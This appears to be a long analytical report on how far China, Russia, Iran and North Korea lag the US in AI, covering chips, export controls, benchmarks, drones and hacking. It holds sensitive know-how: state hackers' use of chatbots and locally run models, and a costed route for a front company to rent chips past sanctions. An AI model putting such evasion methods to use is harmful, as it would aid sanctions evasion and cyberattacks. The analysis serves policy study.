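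Some American analysts think China is racing to build AGI first. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), describes two state-backed institutes in Beijing as openly aiming to achieve AGI. It also cites Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. SCSP used the memo to call for several American projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, so it had a reason to portray China as a determined competitor.

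Part of this evidence depends on how the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. In Chinese documents it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". Luong argues that Chinese officials use it in the second sense, for broadly capable systems that serve goals such as higher factory output, whether or not they match human intelligence. The same term appears in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, one of the two institutes in SCSP's memo, so the name alone is weak evidence that the government is trying to build AGI.

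Luong argues that China wants cheap open models in every factory. Factories and robots would produce data that American companies cannot easily get, and that data would improve the next models. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, almost nine times as many as the United States. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has adapted to a lack of chips. A government short of chips would promote small, efficient models whether or not it preferred this strategy.

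China's companies seem more interested in the frontier than its government does. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said early in 2026 that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". His concern suggests that he wants to do more than sell cheap software to factories. But he also had an interest in saying so, since a company short of chips gains if Beijing takes the shortage seriously. The measured lag did not grow in the following months, but the delays reported in November are more consistent with his warning.

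Beijing's policy on foreign chips is better evidence of its priorities than its slogans. It has limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, in order to build up its own chip industry. A government that put AGI first would let them buy every chip they could, so the limits suggest that Beijing values self-reliance more than the next few months of AI progress. Its travel controls on frontier researchers show that it also considers them a strategic asset. The evidence is consistent with companies that are racing and a government that wants to stay close to the frontier but would not sacrifice every other goal to do so. The government's position could change quickly if it came to believe that AGI was near and that being second would be dangerous.

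### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of American policy. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, tightens controls on chipmaking machines and disrupts distillation. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, as they are now, and China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Because customers in China can use American chips, Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap AI services around the world from data centres with older Chinese chips. Anthropic's announcement of the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself China is slightly behind.

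Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It sells closed models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and it asks the government to limit its rivals' access to chips, deter them from copying its models and promote American AI abroad. This doesn't make its forecast wrong, and Chinese executives support part of it. One at a large cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge".

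The forecast of 12 to 24 months is harder to justify. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the formula used earlier, with G = 16, an 11-fold gap gives a ten-month lag. A 12-month lag requires a 16-fold gap. A 24-month lag requires a 256-fold gap, and Rhodium Group's most restrictive case reaches only 17-fold. A 12-month lag therefore looks plausible if the controls work and copying becomes harder. A two-year lag would also require, for example, that American AI greatly speed up American research, which Anthropic expects, or that software progress slow down, so that a chip shortage caused a longer delay.

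Other analysts expect the two countries to converge. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the American lead had fallen from three years or more in 2022, by some experts' estimates, to months and then seemingly to weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article and had just previewed one of the models the article discussed. Evaluators put Kimi K3 about five months behind. The fall from years to months is better supported, but it happened while Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips and copy American models with fewer obstacles.

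According to the Stanford research that Rogelberg described, China's supply of researchers is a challenge that "export controls and computing investments alone cannot address". China has the people to use more chips well, so its lag could shrink quickly if export controls on chips failed. But it already had most of those people when it fell months behind, which suggests that talent alone will not close the gap.

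Luong cautions that American controls restrict the chips used to train frontier models but do little to stop China from collecting data in its factories. That data could give China better robots and industrial software even if its best general models fell two years behind. It would not obviously help with hacking or AI research, where a lead in general models may matter most.

### Signs of a change of path

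If China were about to draw level or fall years behind, outsiders could see several developments before the change appeared in average test scores, though no single event would be enough to show it.

| What to watch | Towards parity | Towards a lag of years |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases | Z.ai and Moonshot keep to a six-month rhythm and do well on private tests | A year or more passes between major models |
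| American chips | Washington grants many more licences and Beijing lets companies use them | Washington withdraws the licences and enforces the new rental rule |
| Chinese chips | A developer trains a near-frontier model entirely on Huawei's chips | Developers use Huawei's chips mainly to run finished models |
| Use of compute | Beijing pools chips for one or two developers | AI Plus takes most new chips |
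| Capital spending | Chinese spending grows faster than American spending | Chinese spending stays flat while American spending rises |
| Researchers | More experienced people return from abroad | Graduates leave early to avoid travel controls |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. If Chinese developers stopped trying to match the best American models and focused on cheap industrial ones, their lag would grow even if Beijing was content with the result. To distinguish this choice from a failure to keep up, analysts would need to know whether the companies had enough chips for a frontier training run and chose to use them for something else.

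The first evidence of whether the new restrictions are pushing China further behind should come in early 2027. Foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get American licences, and Z.ai may release GLM-5.5 by the end of March. If it does, and the model matches American models from autumn 2026 on tests that Z.ai did not choose, the restrictions will not yet have widened the gap.

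## Russia and Iran: skilled people without enough chips

Russia and Iran both train good engineers, but neither can make advanced chips or, because of sanctions, buy them openly. The AI each could build itself is therefore years behind. Both still use capable AI because anyone can download open models and many weapons and hacking tools need little computing power.

Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Reports of Russian shortages often come from exiled Russian media or Ukraine, while reports of Russian successes come from state companies and state media. Most public accounts of how Iranian hackers use AI come from the American companies whose models they used.

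### Russia's people, chips and money

Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek site To Vima. Anna Fedosova, who left Russia's technology industry and now runs a startup in Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers have left. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. New graduates cannot quickly replace people who know how to lead a large training run, because researchers learn that skill on clusters Russia mostly lacks.

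Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TSMC made Russian-designed processors in Taiwan. TSMC then stopped deliveries, which left more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors stranded in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Baikal AI accelerators should appear around 2029 or 2030. Russian chipmakers hope to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, using technology that dates from 2011.

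Until then, Russia depends on imports. In 2024 it imported 84% fewer AI chips than before the war, according to the Journal's analysis of trade data. Grey-market server imports then fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). These numbers are hard to check because smugglers' sales aren't publicly recorded.

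Some restricted chips have still got through. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* notes that the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertised a machine with up to 20 Nvidia H200s in December 2025. Use of GPUs (the graphics chips that run most AI) in Russian clouds rose 507% in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). Use may have risen despite the fall in imports because companies are making more use of chips they already had. The most common card among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take almost 90 of them to hold Kimi K3.

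The largest reported stock of GPUs belongs to Sber, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's work on AI. A person with inside knowledge told RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, that Sber had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. RFE/RL could not confirm the number. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024.

Russia's national AI strategy aims for one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. 500 H100s could reach that speed in the eight-bit arithmetic that AI developers use, but it would take about 15,000 in the far more precise arithmetic of scientific supercomputers. Either way, Huawei's Horinger site, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, is already well beyond Russia's target.

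Russia would also need electricity to run extra chips, and utilities in the Moscow region, where most Russian developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres. Ukrainian drones have also attacked data centres and supercomputers, and Putin has since signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

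Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI raised more than $6 billion. Russian companies have a total of $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, compared with the $635–665 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The American total is about 325 times as large, although it covers more than AI hardware. Russian buyers also pay about twice the pre-war price for restricted electronics, according to *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. Under the formula used earlier, with G = 16, a 325-fold gap in computing power would give a lag of 25 months, and doubling the gap to 650-fold to account for those prices would give 28 months.

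### A state that wants to direct AI

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that Russia has no company like OpenAI because it has weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a small elite that faces no political competition. A lack of talent does not explain it, since Russia had successful technology companies before the war, and Kiselev notes that Russian founders do well elsewhere. Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev doubts that any global corporation would sign such a deal with a company in Russia, where state agencies could demand its data.

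China also has a powerful ruling party and weak courts, yet its developers are only months behind, so institutions can't be the whole explanation. The comparison suggests that chips, money and the size of the home market matter at least as much.

The Kremlin has responded by centralising. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI that includes the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of companies such as Yandex. This could help Sber and Yandex get scarce chips and electricity, but it also makes it harder for others to compete. The software entrepreneur Natalya Kasperskaya fears that the AI law parliament passed in July will have the same effect on competition.

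That law recognises two kinds of Russian AI. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company has developed entirely by itself, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source parts. Developers who want either status must show that their models respect Russia's speech restrictions. The Atlantic Council warns that they may therefore censor more than the law requires.

### Sber builds, and its rivals adapt Chinese models

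Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except Sber's GigaChat build on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex says in its documentation that training its Alice AI model from Qwen's weights took about a tenth of the time it would have taken from scratch. T-Bank, which also acknowledges building on Qwen, says this approach cuts costs by up to 90%.

Sber's GigaChat shows that the Russia Program goes too far when it argues that Russian companies can only adapt existing models, not train their own. In July 2026 Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which has its own mix of design elements, and published checkpoints from its training. The model has 432 billion parameters but uses 28 billion of them for each token. If Sber trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the main run would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s could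 do that in seven weeks at 30% of their top speed.

Sber probably had Nvidia chips newer than the A100, even though these have been under embargo since 2022. It trained GigaChat in an eight-bit number format that the A100 does not support. GigaChat's developers have acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3, and the model uses DeepSeek's published method for saving memory.

### How far behind GigaChat is

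Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the documentation for the model, compares it with its predecessor and with DeepSeek V3.2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 8.6% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Long tasks on a command line | 9.0% | 13.5% | 29.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 73.6% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
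| MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 83.0% | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| RubQ | Factual questions in Russian | 76.1% | 81.0% | 78.3% |
| Average of all 15 tests | | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

On average, the new GigaChat almost matches DeepSeek V3.2. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, which would put GigaChat 15 months behind the frontier when it came out.

The true lag is probably longer, because Sber compared GigaChat with DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode, which is much weaker than the model at its best. Sber also chose the tests, and GigaChat did less than half as well as DeepSeek's model on one of the hardest. Anthropic reported a score of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the coding test SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, 21 months before GigaChat reached 42.6%, although the two companies set up the test differently. A lag of one and a half to two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate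 for July 2026.

Sber's models are improving quickly. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* compared the previous model with a DeepSeek model from March 2025, and the next version came close to one from the end of that year. Sber unveiled GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, and experts put its cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million), according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, describes a model that can work alone for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. The release's examples, such as moving a Mario game to a Mac, don't show how the model compares with others.

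A centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors AI for the government gave a longer estimate in December 2025, putting Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Officials have little reason to exaggerate the lag, except perhaps to seek funding. In September 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, and Yandex's head of AI development also acknowledged that Russia was behind, according to the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru.

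Both estimates may be right. GigaChat's scores depend on smuggled chips and Chinese methods, so they make Russia look more self-sufficient than it is. With only its own people, chips and money, Russia would be much more than two years behind, because it cannot yet make the chips for a training run.

### Foreign models in Russia

Russian companies don't have to wait for GigaChat to catch up. When GigaChat 3.5 came out, they could already download Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scores 152.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, eight points more than DeepSeek V3.2. At the frontier's recent pace, an eight-point gain takes about seven months.

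Many Russian companies use Chinese models. Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%, according to *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) by the exiled outlet Meduza, which cites the Russian daily Kommersant. Yandex built Alice AI on Qwen, so Chinese developers also contributed to the models behind its 54%. In early 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) reported Sber's view that Qwen was nearly unusable in Russian. Chinese models are easier for Russians to pay for than American ones, since Russian bank cards no longer work abroad.

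Putin wants the government, the security services and the armed forces to rely only on Russian AI. But CSIS finds that Russian developers adapt foreign models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. The entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin in December 2025 that officials who used Western chatbots for their daily work would leak state secrets. An open model running on a Russian server avoids that risk, even if a foreign company trained it.

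### Iran's smaller base

Iran has strong engineering universities, above all Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, but many of their best graduates leave for North America and Europe. The country has no factory that can make modern AI chips, and American sanctions bar it from buying them. Companies must get hardware through middlemen, and inflation and sanctions leave them little money to pay for it.

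Iranian technology companies grew quickly in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign competitors and local versions of Amazon and Uber appeared. According to Kiselev, members of the elite then seized the successful businesses, and many founders gave up because they could not defend themselves in court. Investors who expect to lose a successful company have little reason to fund years of AI research.

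Iran's government has tried to fill the gap with a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University. State media presented a prototype in March 2025 and said it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. American and Israeli strikes in 2026 damaged the country's AI infrastructure, and Iran is now rebuilding it. The government also plans a national GPU farm, a shared pool of chips for researchers and companies.

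Iran's power shortages, which closed offices and caused blackouts in much of the country in 2025, would limit a large farm more than a small one. A thousand H100s and their cooling need roughly 1.5 megawatts, which a city's grid can usually spare, though the supply must be uninterrupted. A farm the size of Horinger would need more than a hundred times as much power. For a small farm, finding the chips will probably be harder than powering them.

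Iranian developers mostly adapt foreign models. Dorna, a Persian model from the Iranian company Part AI, is Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. That training took a tiny fraction of the computing power Meta used to train Llama 3. Iran has no large model trained from scratch, so there is no score from which to calculate how far behind it is in building such models.

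If Iran could put together a thousand H100s, it would have about 1/1,500 of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Under the compute formula, that implies a rough lag of more than two and a half years at G = 16. The formula assumes Iran's researchers are as experienced as the leader's, so the real lag is probably longer. Iran's lag in use could still be only a few months, since three good servers are enough to run one copy of Kimi K3.

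### Why Russia can still build autonomous drones

A drone can recognise a tank using a small model trained for that one task. Engineers can train the model on a few GPUs and run it on a computer inside the drone. Russia's V2U drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module made for robots, and uses it to navigate without satellite signals. A hundred smuggled modules can equip a hundred drones, but training a frontier model takes far more than a hundred H100s.

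CSIS thinks Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found enough computing power for AI but no parts that would let an operator control them. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate by recognising markings on one another. Kontur disagrees, listing the V2U among drones with some autonomous functions and writing that no fully autonomous ones are known. The two may partly disagree about what counts as fully autonomous, since a drone without a radio link has to finish its mission alone even if a person chose the area beforehand.

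Partial autonomy is already valuable. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but software that has locked on to a target can still complete the attack. A defence industry source told the state news agency TASS in August 2025 that all new Russian drone models in the combat zone had this function. That is probably an exaggeration, but Kontur also finds target recognition and terminal guidance in several Russian drones, including newer versions of the Geran, which Russia developed from Iran's Shahed.

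The war helps Russia improve these systems. Volunteers and small companies try out designs, and the state pays to mass-produce those that work at the front. Private drone schools teach soldiers to use new equipment and pass the soldiers' complaints back to the engineers. Kronshtadt, a company that promised ambitious AI for its large drones, has achieved much less on the battlefield. Russia also tolerates errors that other armed forces might not. CSIS reports that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

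Russia still depends on Western technology. Of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS traced in Russian drones, more than half came from US-based companies, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%. China matters more as a transit route, since about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through it in 2023, according to Kontur. These parts are cheap, have many civilian uses and pass through thousands of sellers, so export controls raise their price more than they reduce the supply.

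### Iranian hacking and influence operations

Iran's hackers and propagandists have used American models without having to build or download one. In August 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media posts about the American election and the war in Gaza. Most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. Two months later, OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, including its default passwords.

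Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the state-backed hackers it tracked. They used Gemini to research defence organisations, look for software flaws and write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. Iranians also accounted for three quarters of Gemini use by influence operations. Google concluded that AI had made these groups faster but had not given them significant new abilities.

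Those conclusions need some caution, because OpenAI and Google have an interest in showing that they catch misuse and that their models do little harm, and neither can see what a group does with an open model it runs on its own server. Models have also become much better at hacking since then, and Iran could run Kimi K3 without an account that an American company might close. Phishing and propaganda depend less on the newest models, because older ones already write fluent English and Hebrew.

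### What China could change

China could raise Russia's supply of chips considerably by giving up a small share of its own. One per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be 15,000 chips, with the computing power of about 8,800 H100s, which is close to the number of GPUs that Sber reportedly gathered in three years. A shipment that doubled Sber's computing power would shorten the lag by only about three months at G = 16. Iran would gain more from the same shipment. If it started with a thousand H100s, it would end up with almost ten times as much computing power and cut its lag by about ten months, provided it had the engineers to use the chips.

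So far, China has offered little. Gref went there in May 2026 to ask for China's best chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Reuters also reported that month that Sber is competing with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware expected Sber to face a long wait, in *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. The Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong have been unwilling to make Russia's own processors because they fear American sanctions. Some Chinese hardware does reach Russia. Moscow State University is building a closed AI system on Chinese chips, according to *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, an article in the exiled science outlet T-invariant.

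Russia has also looked to Kazakhstan, whose president told Putin in November that Sber and Yandex were welcome there. In Kazakhstan, the financial group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. There is no evidence that it intends to serve Russian customers, and its founder has cut his business ties with Russia. The November 2026 American rule on rented chips also covers customers based in Russia.

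Selling access to models would be easier for China than selling chips, since one data centre can serve customers in many countries. But each Russian or Iranian user would still use computing power that Chinese companies need. Sharing the weights of a finished model costs China almost nothing, and China's open-weight models are already better than any that Russia or Iran has built. While its own companies are short of chips, China has little reason to offer much more than that, unless it decides that stronger Russian or Iranian AI is worth delaying its own.

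## North Korea: far behind in building, closer in use

No public evidence shows that North Korea has trained a large language model, but its hackers use other countries' models, and its programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies that develop AI. Outsiders know little about AI work inside the country. They rely on state media, scientific papers, defectors, security companies and South Korean intelligence, and several of the most important claims have only one source.

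### Universities, institutes and papers

North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s, at first on problems such as forecasting air pollution, according to *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a study by the Washington research programme 38 North. The government opened an AI research institute in 2013. In 2021 it moved the institute into a new Ministry of Information Industry, after rivalry between agencies had delayed earlier plans. Many universities have taught AI since 2018.

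North Korean researchers publish very little abroad. In 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hyuk Kim searched a database of peer-reviewed work for about 800 technical terms. Of more than 2.5 million papers from 2017 to 2023, 161 had a North Korean author, which put the country 145th out of 160. The count misses research published in North Korea's own journals. Some of the 161 papers may also have little to do with AI, because the search terms cover general statistics.

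About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, many of them from universities near the border. The UN Security Council banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016, but joint papers continued to appear. Some may have come from projects that started before the ban.

North Korea's published research is small in scale. A 2022 article in a North Korean journal describes a program that learned to fight simulated artillery battles by trial and error. It earned points for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for surviving longer. Such an experiment could probably run on one good graphics card.

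North Korea has talented programmers. Special schools select children who are good at mathematics, and in 2023 students from two Pyongyang universities took the top four places in an online contest run by the American company HackerEarth. However, a coding contest doesn't test the skills needed to lead a large training run. A programmer who graduated from one of those universities and later defected told NK Insider, in *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, that the country has the talent to develop generative AI but would have difficulty getting foreign contacts, internet access and fast hardware.

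### Chips, electricity and internet access

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many AI chips it has. In November 2025, a think tank linked to South Korea's intelligence service found that North Korean researchers had used banned Nvidia cards for facial recognition and voice synthesis. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* identifies the card as the GeForce RTX 2700, but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. If the think tank meant the RTX 2070, a 2018 gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory, North Korea would need 175 of them to hold Moonshot's Kimi K3.

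Some agencies may have much better chips. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reported in January that trading companies were bringing in top-of-the-line GPUs for the agencies that oversee hacking teams and military research. The story relies on one unnamed person in China and does not give the number of GPUs. It is compatible with the South Korean findings, because security agencies would probably get new chips before a civilian institute did.

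Electricity is a lesser obstacle at this scale. A Korean study of the country's AI strategy, *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), lists energy, weak hardware and a lack of data among the main constraints. But, as in Iran, a small cluster would need little power, and the state could probably reserve that much for a favoured site even if homes and factories went without.

Fewer than 100,000 people in North Korea are thought to have access to the World Wide Web, and most of them are probably foreigners or members of the political elite. Almost everyone else can use only a closed national network. Most engineers therefore depend on a colleague who has permission to use the web to look up a new method or download a model for them.

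The newest known institution is Research Center 227, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency that runs most of the country's hacking. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, a review of the evidence by the security blogger cyberwarrior76, reports that the centre opened in Pyongyang on 9 March 2025 with about 90 specialists and works around the clock. Its job is to develop AI tools for hackers, such as programs that write phishing messages or find ways to exploit software flaws. This account comes mainly from the security company DTEX and from Daily NK, and nobody has publicly linked a particular attack to the centre. The specialists could adapt existing models for hacking, but there is no sign that they have the chips to train a large one.

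### A rough range for the lag in building

There is no reliable public estimate of how far behind North Korea is in building AI. It has no model to test, so the gap can only be estimated from its likely inputs. The table assumes that North Korea could gather chips with the computing power of 10 to 1,000 H100s for one project. It compares them with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has the power of 1,475,000 H100s, using the compute formula from earlier, where G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute.

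| H100s available | Lag at G = 16 | Lag at G = 10 | Time for a training run of GPT-3's size (2020) | Time for a run of GPT-4's size (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 6 days | 14 months |
| 100 | 3.5 years | 4.2 years | 2 months | almost 12 years |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 5.2 years | 20 months | over 100 years |

The formula assumes that North Korea's engineers are as skilled as the leader's. If they needed ten times as much compute for the same result because of inexperience, the lag would grow by another ten to twelve months. That puts the lag at roughly three to six years.

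As a check, the same calculation gives a lag of 22 months for Sber, if the 9,000 GPUs it reportedly gathered are treated as H100s. That is within the range of one and a half to two years suggested by the test scores of GigaChat, Sber's model. One match doesn't prove the method works, and the formula is less reliable for North Korea, which has far fewer chips than Sber.

The range also assumes that North Korea can use smuggled chips and methods that others have published. With only chips it could make itself, it could not train a large language model at all, so its lag could not be measured in years. Catching up could also take longer than the lag, because a country with a hundred H100s will not reach today's frontier in six years unless it gets many more.

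### Chatbots and models on its own servers

North Korea is much closer to the frontier in using AI than in building it. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, was using language models to research software flaws and draft phishing messages. OpenAI banned a set of North Korean accounts a year later. Soon afterwards, a North Korean propaganda outlet released a video of scholars learning about ChatGPT (Jung, 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*). The video doesn't prove that the scholars could log in, but later evidence shows that the bans did not keep Kimsuky out.

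That evidence comes from Genians, a South Korean security company that published its findings in August 2026. It had spent months studying logs from a server that Kimsuky used to control hacked computers. In one case, an operator typed a question in Korean about turning off a feature of Microsoft's antivirus software, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT.

More importantly, Kimsuky had installed three programs for running language models on its own machine: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Someone had started Ollama at least once, because the machine held key files that the program creates only on its first run. GPT4All had a database for searching the user's documents and answering questions about them, which would help a hacker sort through thousands of stolen files. The group had also collected speech recognition software, which could transcribe stolen recordings,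 and components for building AI agents.

Genians found no training data and no models that Kimsuky had trained or adapted. Many of the saved files were Korean-language tutorials, and the company concluded that the group was still learning how to add existing AI to its attacks.

All of this comes from one company, Genians, which sells software that it recommends against this kind of attack. News reports such as AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) attribute the findings to Genians alone. The detail in the logs makes the account credible, and the operator's typing contained North Korean spellings. cyberwarrior76 treats one recovered request, to check some material for exposed wallet details and passwords, as proof that Kimsuky already uses AI to search stolen data. But Genians found no record that the operator had sent the request to any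 AI system.

Genians does not say how good the models on the server were. Models small enough to run on a single computer trail the frontier by up to about a year, while an agency with the few servers needed to run Kimi K3 would be only about four months behind. North Korea is therefore probably between a few months and a year behind in using AI, at least in its best-equipped units. When the group uses a model on its own server, it also leaves no record with an American company.

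So far, AI seems to have helped North Korea's weaker hackers most. cyberwarrior76 cites research by the security company Expel on a group that stole about $12 million in three months even though its members could not write code without AI. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not seen any state's hackers use AI to achieve a breakthrough. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, and North Korean methods are changing too. In November, Google described attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe in which suspected North Korean hackers used AI coding assistants to spread malware (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*).

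### Remote workers inside AI companies

North Korean programmers hold remote jobs under false names and send their pay home. *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) describes how they have found work at some of the world's biggest companies. AI makes the deception easier, as applicants use it to write CVs, change their voices and faces on video calls, and answer interview questions.

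In February 2026, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* described one such interview. A North Korean had befriended a genuine recruiter in Florida, who got him an interview with an organisation that works on AI. During the call, he copied the subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and gave its answers as his own. The interview seemed to go well. That day, about 20 other companies also showed interest in hiring him for AI development jobs.

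An investigator observed this in March 2025 and recorded it in an unpublished analysis, so outsiders cannot check the details. It is one case, and the article doesn't report whether the applicant got the job, but it shows how one person could seek work at many AI companies at once.

Besides earning a salary for North Korea, a worker who does get in learns how a modern AI team works, which is hard to learn in Pyongyang, and may see the company's unpublished code and data. 38 North reports that most of these workers only earn money, while a smaller group has permission to steal their employers' technology. Some of what they learn may reach Research Center 227 and other new AI units near the universities that train the country's programmers.

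How much this shortens the lag depends on the employer. Most companies that advertise AI jobs build products on someone else's model, so a worker there would learn more about using AI than about training it. A worker at a frontier developer might see training methods or even get access to the weights. The weights would be far more useful to North Korea because it lacks the chips for a frontier training run.

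### What stolen cryptocurrency can and cannot buy

North Korean hackers stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to cyberwarrior76. This latest full-year figure is an estimate, because investigators have to work out who was behind each theft. It is about half of what Anthropic spent on research compute that year, and around 30 to 40 times the estimated cost of Sber's GigaChat 4.

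North Korea could not spend all of this money on AI, because laundering it costs money and the state also has to pay for weapons, construction and imports. These demands may grow. *North Korea's surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests* (Sokolin, 2026) relays a South Korean forecast that the economy will weaken when Russia needs fewer North Korean arms.

Even so, money is probably not the main obstacle. A few million dollars would pay for smuggled GPUs, stolen passwords and subscriptions to the best commercial models. But no manufacturer will sell North Korea the hundred thousand chips for a frontier cluster at any price, and smugglers could hardly move that many across the border unnoticed. North Korea also can't hire the people it needs. It could match the pay of a senior researcher in Beijing, but few researchers would move to Pyongyang, and anyone who did would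 risk sanctions and a ruined career.

**Renting chips** is the most plausible way around the embargo. A front company that rented 500 H100s in one data centre for three months would pay about $3.2 million, at an assumed $3 an hour for each chip. That is less than 0.2% of the 2025 haul. At 30% of their top speed, the chips could do 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, almost as many as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra probably took to train. The rental would also be below the threshold of about 760 H100s in the new US rule on rented chips.

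American sanctions forbid selling such a service to North Korea, so the front company would have to deceive the provider for all three months. It would also need chips for experiments beforehand and engineers who could keep a large run going. There is no public evidence that North Korea has tried this. But 38 North warned that cloud services could undermine controls designed for physical goods, and a country whose workers routinely pass identity checks is well placed to attempt it. If it succeeded, its lag could shrink from several years to something closer to Russia's for as long as it could keep renting.

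### Central direction and isolation

Kim Jong Un can decide what his country's best engineers work on. In March 2025 he named drones and AI as the most important fields to develop in military technology. The state announced a planned rise of 9.0% in its science budget for 2025, compared with 3.8% for the budget as a whole, but it does not publish the amounts, and the science budget also includes space research. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* notes that state media describe AI as a joint task for institutes, universities and factories.

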